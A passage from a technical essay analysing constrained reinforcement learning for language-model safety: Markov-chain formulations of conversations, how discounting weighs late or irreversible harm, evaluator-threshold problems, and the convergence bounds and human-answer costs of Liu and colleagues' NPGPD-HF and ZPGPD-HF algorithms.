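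*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) does a similar count for real models. A model that has T possible tokens and reads at most K tokens at a time has roughly T^K states. For GPT-3, this makes about 10^9632 possible one-token transitions, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training data. Most of the states are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that about T × b^(K−1) of them are plausible, where b is the number of tokens that can reasonably follow any text. Even if b were only 50, GPT-3 would still have more than 10^3480 plausible states.

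If the state includes the full history and a conversation can continue forever, the set of states is infinite. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* allows sequences of any length. To keep the set finite, a developer can cap the length and number of messages. With discounting, the cap on the number of messages matters little because very late replies have little weight.

Using the model's context window as the cap works less well. Once the window is full, the oldest tokens drop out, but the user may still remember them. The user's next message can then depend on text that is no longer in the state, which breaks the Markov condition.

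### What the transcript leaves out

Gao and colleagues hide each customer's traits and demands from the agent. Two customers might write the same complaint about cold food even though one wants an apology and the other wants a full refund. The Markov condition still holds, because each possible next message has a definite probability given the transcript, averaged over the kinds of customer who could have written it.

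Harmlessness scores need the same kind of averaging. Suppose 5% of the people who ask how to open a locked back door are burglars. Giving instructions scores 0 for harmlessness if the person is a burglar and 1 otherwise, so the expected score is 0.95. No policy can refuse only the burglars, because their transcripts look the same as everyone else's.

The model can ask about the house first. If 90% of the homeowners and 20% of the burglars give a convincing answer, burglars make up only 1.2% of the people who do, so the expected harmlessness of giving instructions rises to 0.988. The question moves the conversation into a state where helping is safer, and a one-step model can't represent that change.

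This calculation requires knowing the percentages. Annotators who see only the transcript have to guess the user's intent, and if they are too trusting, a policy can be measured as meeting the harmlessness floor when it actually falls below it.

The transcript sometimes omits events as well as intentions. Gao and colleagues also tested their agents on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which both the agent and the customer can use tools that change the shared situation. The benchmark models these tasks as partially observable. Liu and colleagues leave partial observability to future work.

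### When users change their behaviour

The formulation also assumes that the transition probabilities P stay fixed. P can still describe how users react to what the model says, such as by getting angry or rephrasing the request after a refusal, because the refusal is in the transcript. But P would have to change if people started to behave differently because the policy had changed.

For example, suppose an agent issues vouchers to 20% of easy-going customers and 60% of persistent ones. If a fifth of customers are persistent, the overall rate is 28%, which is within the limit. Once people learn that persistence makes a voucher more likely, the share of persistent customers might rise to two fifths. The overall rate would then be 36%, even though the agent's policy hasn't changed.

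Gao and colleagues' experiments include a limited test of changed transitions. They used Qwen2.5-32B to play the customers during training and DeepSeek-V3.2 during evaluation. The 14B agent stayed within the voucher limit, but the 7B agent did not. The results don't show whether changing the simulator caused the 7B agent's failure, and neither simulator learned from experience with the agent.

Attackers have a strong reason to adapt. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) measure safety against the worst attacker in a defined class, where attackers choose each message after seeing the conversation so far. If P comes from ordinary conversations, a policy can meet the floor in training and fall below it when attackers discover the policy's weaknesses.

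Developers can collect new conversations after release and train again, much as Dai and colleagues added new attacks between rounds. This updates P, but the convergence proofs assume that P stays fixed during training, so they do not show that repeated rounds of adaptation will converge.

### Harm that builds up over several replies

Adding up each step's harmlessness score may seem to miss harm that comes from a combination of replies. For example, an assistant might recommend vinegar for cleaning a kettle and, two replies later, recommend adding bleach, and each suggestion might look acceptable by itself.

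The formulation can handle this case because g depends on the state as well as the action. The reply about bleach can score 0 if the transcript already mentions vinegar, and higher if it doesn't. The scorer must therefore read the whole transcript, since the danger isn't apparent from the latest reply alone.

The score should also cover only the harm that the new reply adds. If annotators marked the entire transcript as unsafe at every later step, a mistake followed by nine faultless replies would count as ten harmful steps. But if the agent could have corrected the mistake in later replies and didn't, a low score for those replies might be justified.

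People may not judge conversations by adding up their parts. Liu and colleagues' algorithms use evaluators' comparisons of whole trajectories and assume that these reflect differences in discounted totals. With γ = 0.9, a conversation whose three replies score 1, 1 and 0 for harmlessness totals 1.90, while one that scores 0.6 on all three replies totals 1.63, so the first counts as safer. Someone who judges a conversation by its worst reply would choose the second, and an algorithm that models this choice as a difference between totals would learn the wrong scores.

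Harm can also build up across conversations. If two people each obtain half of a dangerous set of instructions and later combine the halves, no single transcript contains both. An assistant that treats each conversation separately has no state that records the combined harm.

### From a table to a neural network

Liu and colleagues' policy is a table with a separate parameter for each action in each state, so changing the reply to one transcript doesn't affect the replies to any others. One of their algorithms also needs sample conversations for every entry in the table, which is possible only for small problems.

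A neural network uses the same parameters for all transcripts. This is necessary in practice because nearly every real conversation is new, and a table with a separate entry for each transcript would have learned nothing about it. Gao and colleagues' 14B agent completed 28% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench on the first attempt, compared with 20% for the version trained by imitation, although neither had trained on airline tasks. But because the parameters are shared, teaching a model to refuse one request can also make it refuse others.

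This affects two guarantees, the first of which is strong duality. Paternain and colleagues' result for networks requires that the network can closely imitate every policy, and nobody can check that across 10^3480 transcripts.

The second is convergence. Ding and colleagues prove a bound for policies that share parameters. After T updates, the average shortfall in the reward value is at most

C/((1−γ)⁵√T) + e_r/(1−γ) + 2e_g/((1−γ)²ξ).

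Here C is a constant, ξ is the Slater margin, and e_r and e_g measure how badly the shared parameters approximate the ideal updates for reward and utility. More training shrinks the first term but may not shrink the other two. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, the bound multiplies e_r by 10 and e_g by 2,000. An e_g of 0.001 could therefore permit a shortfall of 2 on a scale that runs to 10. This is a worst case, and actual training may do much better. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) finds a similar limitation for continuous states and actions, where training with approximate values converges only to a region around the optimum.

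Liu and colleagues' guarantee also applies to the average performance of all the policies produced during training, not to the final policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that developers can't average the parameters of a large model to obtain a policy with that performance. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit. Developers could also save every version of the model and choose one at random for each conversation. This would reproduce the average exactly, but some users would get early versions that break the constraint.

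## A long conversation: how discounting weighs late harm

A policy can meet the harmlessness floor and still be far more harmful on the fiftieth turn of a conversation than on the first. Suppose a conversation never ends, and each turn scores 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. Let t count the turns from 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the maximum discounted total is 10, so a floor of b = 9.9 allows harmful turns to reduce the total by at most 0.1.

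A harmful turn at step t adds 0.9^t to the loss. As before, a policy with a 1% chance of harm on every turn just passes. If the first turn is certain to be harmful and all the others are safe, the loss is 1, and the policy fails by a wide margin. Moving the harmful turn later reduces the loss to 0.109 at t = 21 and 0.098 at t = 22, so the policy passes if that turn comes at t = 22 or later.

A policy that becomes harmful at step T and stays harmful loses 0.9^T + 0.9^(T+1) + …, which equals 10 × 0.9^T. For T = 44, the loss is 0.097. A model could therefore cause no harm for 44 turns, harm the user on every later turn, and still meet a 99% standard.

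If γ rises to 0.99 and the standard stays at 99%, b becomes 99 out of a possible 100, and the permitted loss rises from 0.1 to 1. A single turn can lose at most 1, so harm that is certain on one turn satisfies the constraint whenever it occurs, even on the first turn. Permanent harm starting at turn t loses 100 × 0.99^t, so it satisfies the constraint only if t is at least 459.

| | γ = 0.9, b = 9.9 | γ = 0.99, b = 99 | γ = 0.99, b = 99.9 |
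|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted loss | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Highest steady rate of harm | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| One certain harmful turn passes | from t = 22 | at any t | from t = 230 |
| Permanent harm passes | from t = 44 | from t = 459 | from t = 688 |

Raising γ extends the constraint further into the conversation, but it also increases the permitted loss, so a single early harm fits within the limit more easily. The last column shows that a stricter average can offset this, but the permitted steady rate of harm is then ten times lower. A developer chooses only γ and b, so can't set all three limits independently.

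Discounting shrinks the weight of late harm, but it shrinks the helpfulness gained by the same factor, so the low weight doesn't by itself make training favour late harm. In the repeated-request example, the best policy gave a full answer to one dangerous request in 90 and had a reward value of 1.089. Refusing until t = 43 and then answering every request in full also meets the floor and has a reward value of 1.086, so the two policies barely differ under the training objective.

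Delay does reduce the discounted cost when the cost is unavoidable. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) describes an agent that must eventually reach a target, at a cost, but can wait without incurring any. Each extra step of waiting lowers the discounted cost, so the agent always has reason to wait longer, and no policy is optimal. An assistant that must eventually give someone distressing news would have the same reason to stall if the scorer counted the news as harm.

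### The chance that the conversation gets that far

The best argument for discounting uses the earlier interpretation of γ as the probability that the conversation continues after each reply. With γ = 0.9, only about one conversation in 194 reaches t = 50, so harm at that point affects few people. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that applies this interpretation by ending each sampled conversation with a set probability.

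The permitted loss is then the expected number of harmful replies per conversation. With γ = 0.9, conversations average ten replies and the floor allows one harmful reply per ten conversations. With γ = 0.99, they average 100 replies and the floor allows an average of one harmful reply per conversation. Both are 1% of replies, which is why a policy that is certain to cause harm can meet the floor when γ = 0.99. Under the policy that turns harmful at t = 44, with γ = 0.9, fewer than 1% of conversations get that far, but those that do contain ten harmful replies on average.

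A developer who relies on this reading has to avoid counting departures twice. Suppose the training conversations already end with probability 0.1 after each reply, and the objective also multiplies scores by 0.9^t. The effective weight on turn t is then 0.81^t, so with a permitted loss of 0.1, a harm that is certain to occur at turn t satisfies the constraint if t is 11 or later.

If γ is read as the chance that a user stays for another turn, it also predicts how long conversations last, which can be checked against data. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) analysed 4,000 customer-service conversations, of which 24.3% had a single user turn. The median was three user turns and the 95th percentile was ten. A constant γ fits these conversations well, since a 24.3% chance of leaving after each turn would give a median of three and a 95th percentile of 11.

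It fits some general-purpose chats less well. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) counted the exchanges in 98,007 conversations from two public collections, where an exchange is an assistant's reply followed by a user's message.

| Conversations | Mean exchanges | Median | Median if the chance of leaving were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, opt-in collection | 3.3 | 2 | 2 |
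| ChatGPT, publicly shared | 7.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini, publicly shared | 11.2 | 3 | 8 |

The shared chats include more short conversations than a constant γ predicts, balanced by a few very long ones. People chose which chats to publish, so the shared ones may not be typical.

Differences between people can produce this pattern. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that a known, constant risk of stopping leads to ordinary exponential discounting, while an uncertain risk leads to other curves. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives a formula for one common case, in which the stopping rate follows a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. The expected chance of lasting until time t is then 1/(1 + t/β)^α, which eventually falls much more slowly than any γ^t.

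The difference can be large. Suppose 90% of people average five replies and the other 10% average 55. The overall average is still ten, but 4% of conversations reach t = 50, instead of 0.5%. The policy that becomes harmful at t = 44 would give about 2.5 harmful replies per conversation, or roughly a quarter of its replies. Discounting at γ = 0.9 puts that share below 1%.

A developer could replace γ^t with the measured share of conversations that reach turn t. But preferences between the same options may then change as time passes, which never happens with exponential discounting.

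### When harm makes conversations longer

The analysis so far assumes that the length of a conversation doesn't depend on what the model does. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It studies the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 82 messages each, but the median is 14. If the chance of leaving were the same after every message, a mean of 82 would imply a median of about 57.

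Messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues suggest that such topics may keep people talking or may result from long use, and that safeguards may weaken over many turns. The sample isn't representative, and the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. But under any of them, harm is concentrated in the late turns that discounting weighs least. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for cases like this, where risk emerges over time through subtle or evolving cues.

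If the model's replies affect whether people stay, a fixed γ cannot represent the chance that the conversation continues. The formulation can handle this by including departures in the transition probabilities, so that the chance of leaving depends on the transcript. The developer would then set γ close to 1. Keeping γ = 0.9 would count late harm less, even if the model had caused the conversation to last that long.

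### Harm that can't be undone

Giving immediate outcomes more weight than distant ones is reasonable for an answer that saves someone time, but much less so for an injury, which is just as serious after 50 harmless turns. In Moore and colleagues' data, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10% of the messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers point out that even a small error rate can have irreversible consequences.

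The per-turn score treats an irreversible harm as over once the next turn is harmless. Lasting damage can be represented by giving every later turn a score of 0 as well. An irreversible harm at step t then lowers the discounted total by 10 × 0.9^t, the same as permanent harm, so with b = 9.9 the constraint allows it from t = 44 instead of t = 22. The highest steady risk per turn that the constraint allows falls from 1% to about 0.1%. This scoring is stricter at every turn, but it still gives less weight to harm that happens later. It also removes any incentive to avoid further harm afterwards, since nothing the model does can raise the score again. A separate limit on irreversible events would avoid that problem.

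### Someone already deep in the conversation

The floor applies to the expected total from the start of a conversation. The policy that turns harmful at t = 44 has a utility value of 9.903 at the start, but one turn later the value of the remaining conversation is 9.892, which is below the floor, and by t = 44 it is zero. The floor doesn't protect someone who has reached that point, because the policy met it through earlier harmless turns.

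Unlikely events create the same gap. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the example of someone who wants to limit how often they will be broke before retirement. Winning the lottery is so improbable that a plan to squander the winnings hardly changes how often they can expect to be broke, so the original constraint permits any amount of recklessness after a win. The example uses long-run averages, but discounted totals have the same weakness.

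A constraint set at the start can also be too strict later. Chong and colleagues discuss a 1996 example by Haviv, restated here for an assistant. In half of all conversations, 20% of replies are harmful whatever the model does. In the other half, the most helpful policy makes 10% of replies harmful. A limit of 12.5% over all conversations rules this policy out because the average would be 15%, even though the second half would meet the limit on its own. To meet the overall limit, the model has to keep harmful replies in the second half to 5%, which makes up for the harm it can't prevent in the first.

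Requiring a utility value of at least 9.9 from every point the conversation can reach would exclude both kinds of late harm, since a policy about to cause certain harm has a remaining value of at most 9. But if some conversations are harmful whatever the model does, no policy can meet this requirement. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only what the decision-maker can control, which in Haviv's example means applying the limit to the second half alone. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead resolves Haviv's example by using a measure of risk under which the plan chosen at the start remains optimal later.

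### From a discounted total to a probability

A floor on the discounted total limits the chance of any harm up to a given turn, though the limit weakens quickly for later turns. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* proves that a policy whose total loss is at most γ^T δ stays safe through step T with probability at least 1 − δ. Every harmful turn up to step T loses at least γ^T, so the probability of at least one such turn is at most the total loss divided by γ^T.

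With γ = 0.9 and b = 9.9, the chance of harm is at most 10% on the first turn, 29% by t = 10 and 91% by t = 21. From t = 22 the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the chance of harm. No general bound can do better there, because a single harm that is certain to occur at t = 22 or later satisfies the constraint.

To guarantee a 99% chance of staying safe through t = 50, a developer would need a far stricter floor.

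| Constraint | Required floor | Average harm allowed per million turns |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 9.99995 out of 10 | 5 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 99.994 out of 100 | 60 |
| Undiscounted, over 51 turns | 50.99 out of 51 | 196 |

Heavier discounting requires a stricter floor because the floor has to rule out harm even when it is concentrated at t = 50 and has little weight. Confirming a rate of five in a million would also take a very large number of test conversations. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids the conversion by using the probability of staying safe as the constraint, and still trains by adjusting the policy and the multiplier.

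### Totals and averages without discounting

If conversations have a fixed length, a developer can add up the harmlessness scores. Requiring an average of 0.99 over 100 turns allows one harmful turn at any point. If conversations vary in length, the equivalent is to cap the expected number of harmful replies before the conversation ends. When a late harmful reply occurs, it then counts as much as an early one. If a conversation never ends, any steady rate of harm, no matter how small, adds up to an infinite total.

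A long-run average, the measure in Haviv's example, divides the total by the number of turns and takes the limit as that number grows, so it works for endless conversations. Its weakness is the opposite of discounting's. It ignores early harm, because no finite number of harmful turns changes the average. The table shows a 99% standard applied in each form.

| Policy | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Average over 100 turns | Long-run average |
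|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful on 1% of turns | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Harmful once, at t = 0 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Harmful on the first ten turns only | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Harmful from t = 44 onwards | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Harmful from t = 459 onwards | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The long-run average is the least suitable of these for an assistant, because real conversations end and the early turns are the ones most people see. A limit on harmful replies per completed conversation is easier to defend, because it doesn't assume that the user is equally likely to leave after every turn, and anyone can check it by counting.

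### A separate discount factor for harm

Another option is to discount helpfulness at 0.9 and harm at 0.99, so that late harm keeps more of its weight. The blended reward at step t is then r + λ(0.99/0.9)^t g. The weight on harmlessness grows by 10% every turn, so the model becomes more cautious as the conversation goes on.

This has the unwelcome side effect of concentrating harm at the start of the conversation. For the repeated dangerous request with a required average of 0.99, the best policy now answers the first request in full, the second in full 11% of the time, and refuses from then on. Helpfulness loses weight faster than harm does, so the policy uses its whole allowance for harm in the opening turns. Swapping the two discount factors reverses the pattern. The best policy then refuses until t = 42, when it answers some of the time, and answers every request in full from t = 43.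 With equal factors, the timing of harm made almost no difference to the objective, but with unequal factors the objective favors putting the harm at one end of the conversation.

Both policies depend on the turn number as well as the request. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, in general, an optimal policy needs no other information. If any policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy randomises only during an initial stretch and then follows a fixed deterministic rule.

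Feinberg's hardness result doesn't rule out this approach for a single harm constraint, because the result requires almost twice as many constraints as states. Feinberg's paper, *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, also shows that finding the best stationary policy (one that ignores the turn number) is NP-hard when there are several discount factors. The transcript shows how many turns have passed, so a language model's policy doesn't have to ignore the turn number. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) provides a practical algorithm for one objective and one constraint with different discount factors. The algorithm is for problems small enough to write out in full, so a language model would still need an approximate method.

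### Weighting turns by how much safety varies

A scheme from January 2026 chooses the weights from the model's own behaviour. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, trained models that discuss images over several turns. They generated eight versions of each dialogue, had another model score every turn for helpfulness and safety, and gave more weight to turns where the safety scores disagreed. For each turn they calculated

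U = (variance of the safety scores) × e^−(average safety score),

and made the turn's weight proportional to e^U. If the scores are 0 or 1 and half of the versions are unsafe on some turn, that turn gets about 16% more weight than one on which all eight agree.

A turn on which every version is unsafe has zero variance, so U is zero and the turn gets no more weight than one on which every version is safe. Zhu and colleagues write that the exponential factor accounts for consistently unsafe turns, but multiplying it by a variance of zero makes the product zero. This may matter little for training, because GRPO learns from differences between versions and such a turn has none, but U would be badly misleading as a measure of harm.

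They state their goal as a constrained problem, in which the undiscounted average of safety over the dialogue must not fall below a floor. In training, they instead used the reward 0.1 × helpfulness + safety, which does not enforce the floor. On eight-turn dialogues designed to draw out harmful answers, the share of unsafe responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 48.9% to 28.1%, compared with 30.9% for the best of four alternative methods. This is weak evidence about the effect of the turn weights, because the new method also included a first stage that taught the model to refuse, and reinforcement learning without that stage brought only modest gains.

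## Learning from human comparisons: two algorithms and a ten-state simulation

Safe RLHF fits a reward model and a cost model to people's judgements, then trains the language model on the scores from those two models. Liu and colleagues' two algorithms don't use fitted models. Instead, at every training iteration they collect people's judgements of new trajectories and use them directly to update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. Fitted models have known weaknesses, because developers have no true scores to check them against and the policy, as it changes, produces conversations unlike the ones the models learned from. Training without fitted models, however, needs a steady supply of human judgements.

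### Turning votes into score differences

Evaluators answer three questions. Shown two trajectories, they say which is more helpful and which is more harmless. Shown a single trajectory, they say whether it is harmless. A *link function* σ converts a difference in scores into the probability of an answer. For helpfulness,

P(an evaluator picks A over B) = σ(total reward of A − total reward of B).

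The shape of the link function σ depends on how people's judgements vary. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) describes the usual assumption that each person's judgement is a shared value plus a random personal part. A normal distribution for the personal part gives the probit model, and a Gumbel distribution gives the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues allow a different link function for each question but assume that all three functions are known.

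Zhang and Ying's central idea, which Liu and colleagues adopt, is to run the link function backwards. For the logistic curve, a vote share p implies a score difference of

σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If 12 of 16 evaluators prefer trajectory A, the share is 75% and the estimated difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. With 11 votes it would be 0.79, and with 13, 1.47. A unanimous vote would imply an infinite difference, so the algorithms cap the estimate at the largest possible difference, which is about 10 when γ = 0.9. A single vote can therefore change the estimate greatly, from 2.7 with 15 votes to about 10 with 16.

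Because the inverse is curved, errors in the vote share don't cancel out. Suppose the true difference is 1.10, so each evaluator has a 75% chance of picking A. The average estimate depends on how many evaluators judge each pair.

| Evaluators per pair | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 1.27 |
| 64 | 1.12 |

With two evaluators, most votes are unanimous and hit the cap. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because every pair has the same bias. The only remedy is to ask more evaluators about each pair.

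An error in the scale of the link function does less damage. If evaluators are twice as consistent as the designer assumed, every estimated difference in helpfulness comes out twice as large. As in the earlier comparison with fixed weights, this doesn't change the constraint, and the multiplier can rise to compensate as long as it stays below its upper limit.

An error in the link function's shape is harder to correct. Zhang and Ying (2025) argue in *Sign-SZPO* that people's preferences are too complex for a known link function, so their method uses only the direction of a majority vote. It compares the current policy with a slightly altered one, then moves towards the altered policy if it wins and away from it if it loses. This works for a single objective, but a constrained problem also requires the sizes of the differences. If a change makes the model slightly more helpful and much less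 harmless, the two votes show only one gain and one loss, which is too little information to weigh them against each other with a multiplier.

A majority vote can also miss rare harm. Suppose the altered policy's trajectory is 0.3 better in 95% of comparisons and 8 worse in the rest. The altered policy is worse on average, but with a logistic link it wins about 55% of the votes. *Sign-SZPO* reduces this problem by having evaluators compare whole batches of trajectories, though Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not judge the average of a large batch accurately.

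### Whose threshold?

Liu and colleagues model the third question as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose total harmlessness is exactly b:

P(an evaluator says "harmless") = σ(total harmlessness − b).

Inverting the share of "harmless" votes gives an estimate of how far a trajectory is above or below the threshold. Averaging these estimates over many trajectories gives an estimate of V_g − b, which determines whether the multiplier should rise or fall.

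The number b doesn't appear in this calculation. It affects training only through the evaluators' answers, so training enforces the threshold at which they split evenly. If the designer intends b = 9.9 but evaluators split evenly on conversations that total 8, the policy has to average only 0.8 per step instead of 0.99.

Evaluators may also agree with one another more than the model assumes. With b = 9.9 and γ = 0.9, a perfectly harmless conversation is only 0.1 above the threshold, so the logistic link predicts that just 52.5% of evaluators will call it harmless. Real evaluators would presumably be almost unanimous. Suppose 99% of them call a perfect conversation harmless, and 1% say the same of a conversation that opens with a wholly harmful reply. The algorithm would estimate that the first is 4.6 above the threshold and the second 4.6 below, instead of 0.1 above and 0.9 below. The constraint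 would then appear to hold even if half of all conversations opened with a wholly harmful reply, although the intended limit is one in ten.

A developer could avoid this by estimating the third link function from conversations with known scores, but that would bring back some of the modelling the method was meant to avoid.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn the threshold from people. As in Safe RLHF's cost model, a borderline case has a learned cost of zero, so nobody has to specify a numerical limit. But they find that costs learned with a Bradley–Terry model tend to be distributed too symmetrically. True costs often have a long upper tail, because one accident can lead to others.

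For example, suppose nine trajectories in ten have a cost 1 below the limit, and the tenth has a cost 20 above it. The average is 1.1 above the limit, so the policy is unsafe. A cost model could rank and label every trajectory correctly but estimate the tenth's cost as only 3 above the limit. The estimated average would then be 0.6 below the limit, and the policy would appear safe.

Li, Ruan and Geng's solution is a "dead zone", which means that training pushes the cost of an unsafe trajectory above a positive number δ instead of just above zero. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail, and their full method improved both safety and reward on standard safe reinforcement learning benchmarks. The designer has to choose δ, though, and too large a value would presumably make the policy overcautious.

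### Testing every action

Liu and colleagues call their first algorithm NPGPD-HF, short for "natural policy gradient primal-dual method from human feedback". Each iteration has five steps.

1. Starting from every state, sample a trajectory of length H under the current policy. Then do the same for every action in every state, taking that action first and following the policy afterwards.
2. Show M evaluators each trajectory that began with a chosen action, next to the ordinary trajectory from the same state. Ask which is more helpful and which is more harmless, and invert the vote shares.
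3. Sample a trajectory from the usual mix of starting states, ask M evaluators whether it is harmless, and invert that share too.
4. Do all of this N times and average the results.
5. Update the policy and the multiplier.

The averages from the comparisons estimate each action's *advantage*, which here means how much more it would earn than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The algorithm adds the helpfulness advantage to λ times the harmlessness advantage to get a combined advantage A, and then sets

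new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η₁A/(1−γ)),

where η₁ controls the step size. This is the same form as the earlier solution for a KL penalty, with the current policy in place of the reference model.

For example, suppose that 12 of 16 evaluators find a trajectory more helpful when it begins with a full answer, but only 5 of 16 find it more harmless. The estimated advantages are 1.10 for helpfulness and −0.79 for harmlessness. The combined advantage is 0.31 with λ = 1, which makes the full answer more likely, and −0.48 with λ = 2, which makes it less likely.

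The multiplier changes according to

new λ = λ − η₂ × (estimated V_g − b),

and stays between 0 and the upper limit set by the Slater condition.

The convergence theorem uses large policy steps, with η₁ = 2 ln |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the update multiplies the estimated advantage by about 28. If N = 1 and 16 evaluators are evenly split on helpfulness, one changed vote shifts the estimated advantage by 0.25 and changes the action's odds by a factor of about 1,000. A practical version would probably need smaller steps or many more votes.

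The algorithm must also be able to start from any state and try any action. A developer can give a language model any transcript and insert any reply, but a person or another model must then play the user for the rest of the conversation.

### Comparing two versions of the policy

The second algorithm, ZPGPD-HF, randomly changes the whole policy and has people compare the results, so it doesn't need to test every action. "ZPG" stands for "zeroth-order policy gradient", a method that estimates a slope from differences in value alone.

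The policy is a table of d = |S||A| probabilities. The algorithm picks a random direction v in this d-dimensional space and moves the table a distance μ along it. It then samples a trajectory from each version of the policy, with the same starting state. M evaluators say which trajectory is more helpful and which is more harmless, and whether the one from the unchanged policy is harmless. After N such pairs, the estimated gradient for helpfulness is

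(d/μ) × (average inverted vote share) × v.

The algorithm estimates the harmlessness gradient in the same way. It moves the policy along the helpfulness gradient plus λ times the harmlessness gradient, and updates λ as before.

The factor d/μ makes this estimate noisy. With d = 40 and μ = 0.1, it multiplies every error in the average by 400. A larger μ reduces the noise, but it also moves the two policies farther apart, so the difference between them approximates the slope at the current policy less accurately.

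Adding a random vector to a table of probabilities usually means that the entries for a state no longer add up to 1, and some may be negative. The algorithm corrects the table after each update, but it doesn't specify how to turn the perturbed table into a policy that can produce trajectories for people to compare.

Zhang and Ying introduced this approach in a 2024 paper, for conversations of fixed length and with no constraint. They prove convergence only to a *stationary* policy, meaning one that no small change would noticeably improve, though a very different policy might be better. Liu and colleagues prove convergence to the best permitted policy, which is possible because their table can represent every policy.

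### What the theorems guarantee

After T iterations of NPGPD-HF, the average shortfall in the reward value is at most a constant times

1/√T + L√(ln M/M) + γ^H/(1−γ).

The same expression bounds the amount by which the average utility value falls below b. For ZPGPD-HF, the corresponding bound is a constant times

d/T^(1/4) + d^(3/2)(ln M/M)^(1/4) + d^(3/2)√(γ^H/(1−γ)).

(The published theorem has a square root in the middle term of the reward bound, but its proof gives the fourth root shown here, as in the constraint bound.)

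The three terms come from running finitely many iterations, using too few evaluators and stopping trajectories early. The table shows the change needed to halve each term.

| Source of error | NPGPD-HF | ZPGPD-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations, T | 4 times as many | 16 times as many |
| Evaluators, M | More than 4 times as many | More than 16 times as many |
| Length, H, with γ = 0.9 | 7 more steps | 14 more steps |

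Trajectory length is the easiest to fix. With γ = 0.9 and H = 80, the truncation term for NPGPD-HF is only 0.002. With γ = 0.99, the same accuracy would require trajectories of about 1,070 steps. For ZPGPD-HF with d = 40, the truncation term is about 12 even at γ = 0.9 and H = 80, which exceeds the highest possible score of 10.

The evaluator term contains L, the steepest slope of the inverse link functions. For the logistic curve, the slope is 4 near an even split but about 22,000 where the difference in scores is close to 10. With 256 evaluators, the term is about 0.6 with the smaller slope and more than 3,000 with the larger. The theorem has to allow for the larger slope, so its bound is almost uninformative for realistic numbers of evaluators. ZPGPD-HF has a similar problem because its theorem also uses L to set the distance μ. With 256 evaluators, μ would be about 68, but any two policies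 with ten states and four actions are at most 4.5 apart.

These are worst cases, and training may do far better. The theorems are more useful for showing how the errors shrink. Liu and colleagues point out that the number of evaluators and the trajectory length must increase with the number of iterations, so training can start with few evaluators and short trajectories and increase both later. For NPGPD-HF, halving the total error requires four times as many iterations and more than four times as many evaluators per iteration, which means more than 16 times as many human answers.

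These bounds may understate the importance of the number of repetitions, N, which affects only their constants, whereas Zhang and Ying's 2024 bound has a separate term for it. The proof for NPGPD-HF uses the average error of each advantage estimate, but the policy update favours actions that look better by chance, so the errors don't simply average out. They can be large when N = 1, and the bound doesn't seem to account for this.

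The proof for ZPGPD-HF also requires a starting policy at least as helpful as the constrained optimum, such as a model trained for helpfulness alone, although the theorem statement has the inequality reversed.

### Counting the answers

In each repetition, NPGPD-HF needs two answers from every evaluator for each action in each state, plus one about harmlessness overall, for a total of N × M × (2|S||A| + 1) answers per iteration. ZPGPD-HF needs three answers per evaluator in each repetition, so its total is 3NM regardless of problem size. The table gives the totals for ten states, four actions and N = 1.

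| Evaluators, M | NPGPD-HF | ZPGPD-HF |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,296 | 48 |
| 64 | 5,184 | 192 |
| 256 | 20,736 | 768 |

If a trajectory has 80 steps, most of these answers require someone to read two 80-reply conversations.

NPGPD-HF quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows. The earlier two-word language had about 7.6 million combinations of state and action after three replies. With 16 evaluators, one iteration would take about 242 million answers.

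The bounds suggest that ZPGPD-HF would need many more iterations than NPGPD-HF, though each would require less work. Ignoring constants, the iteration term falls to 0.1 after 100 iterations of NPGPD-HF, while ZPGPD-HF would need about 26 billion with d = 40. For a language model, where d is far larger, the guarantee is of no practical use, even though each iteration still needs only 3NM answers.

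### The ten-state simulation

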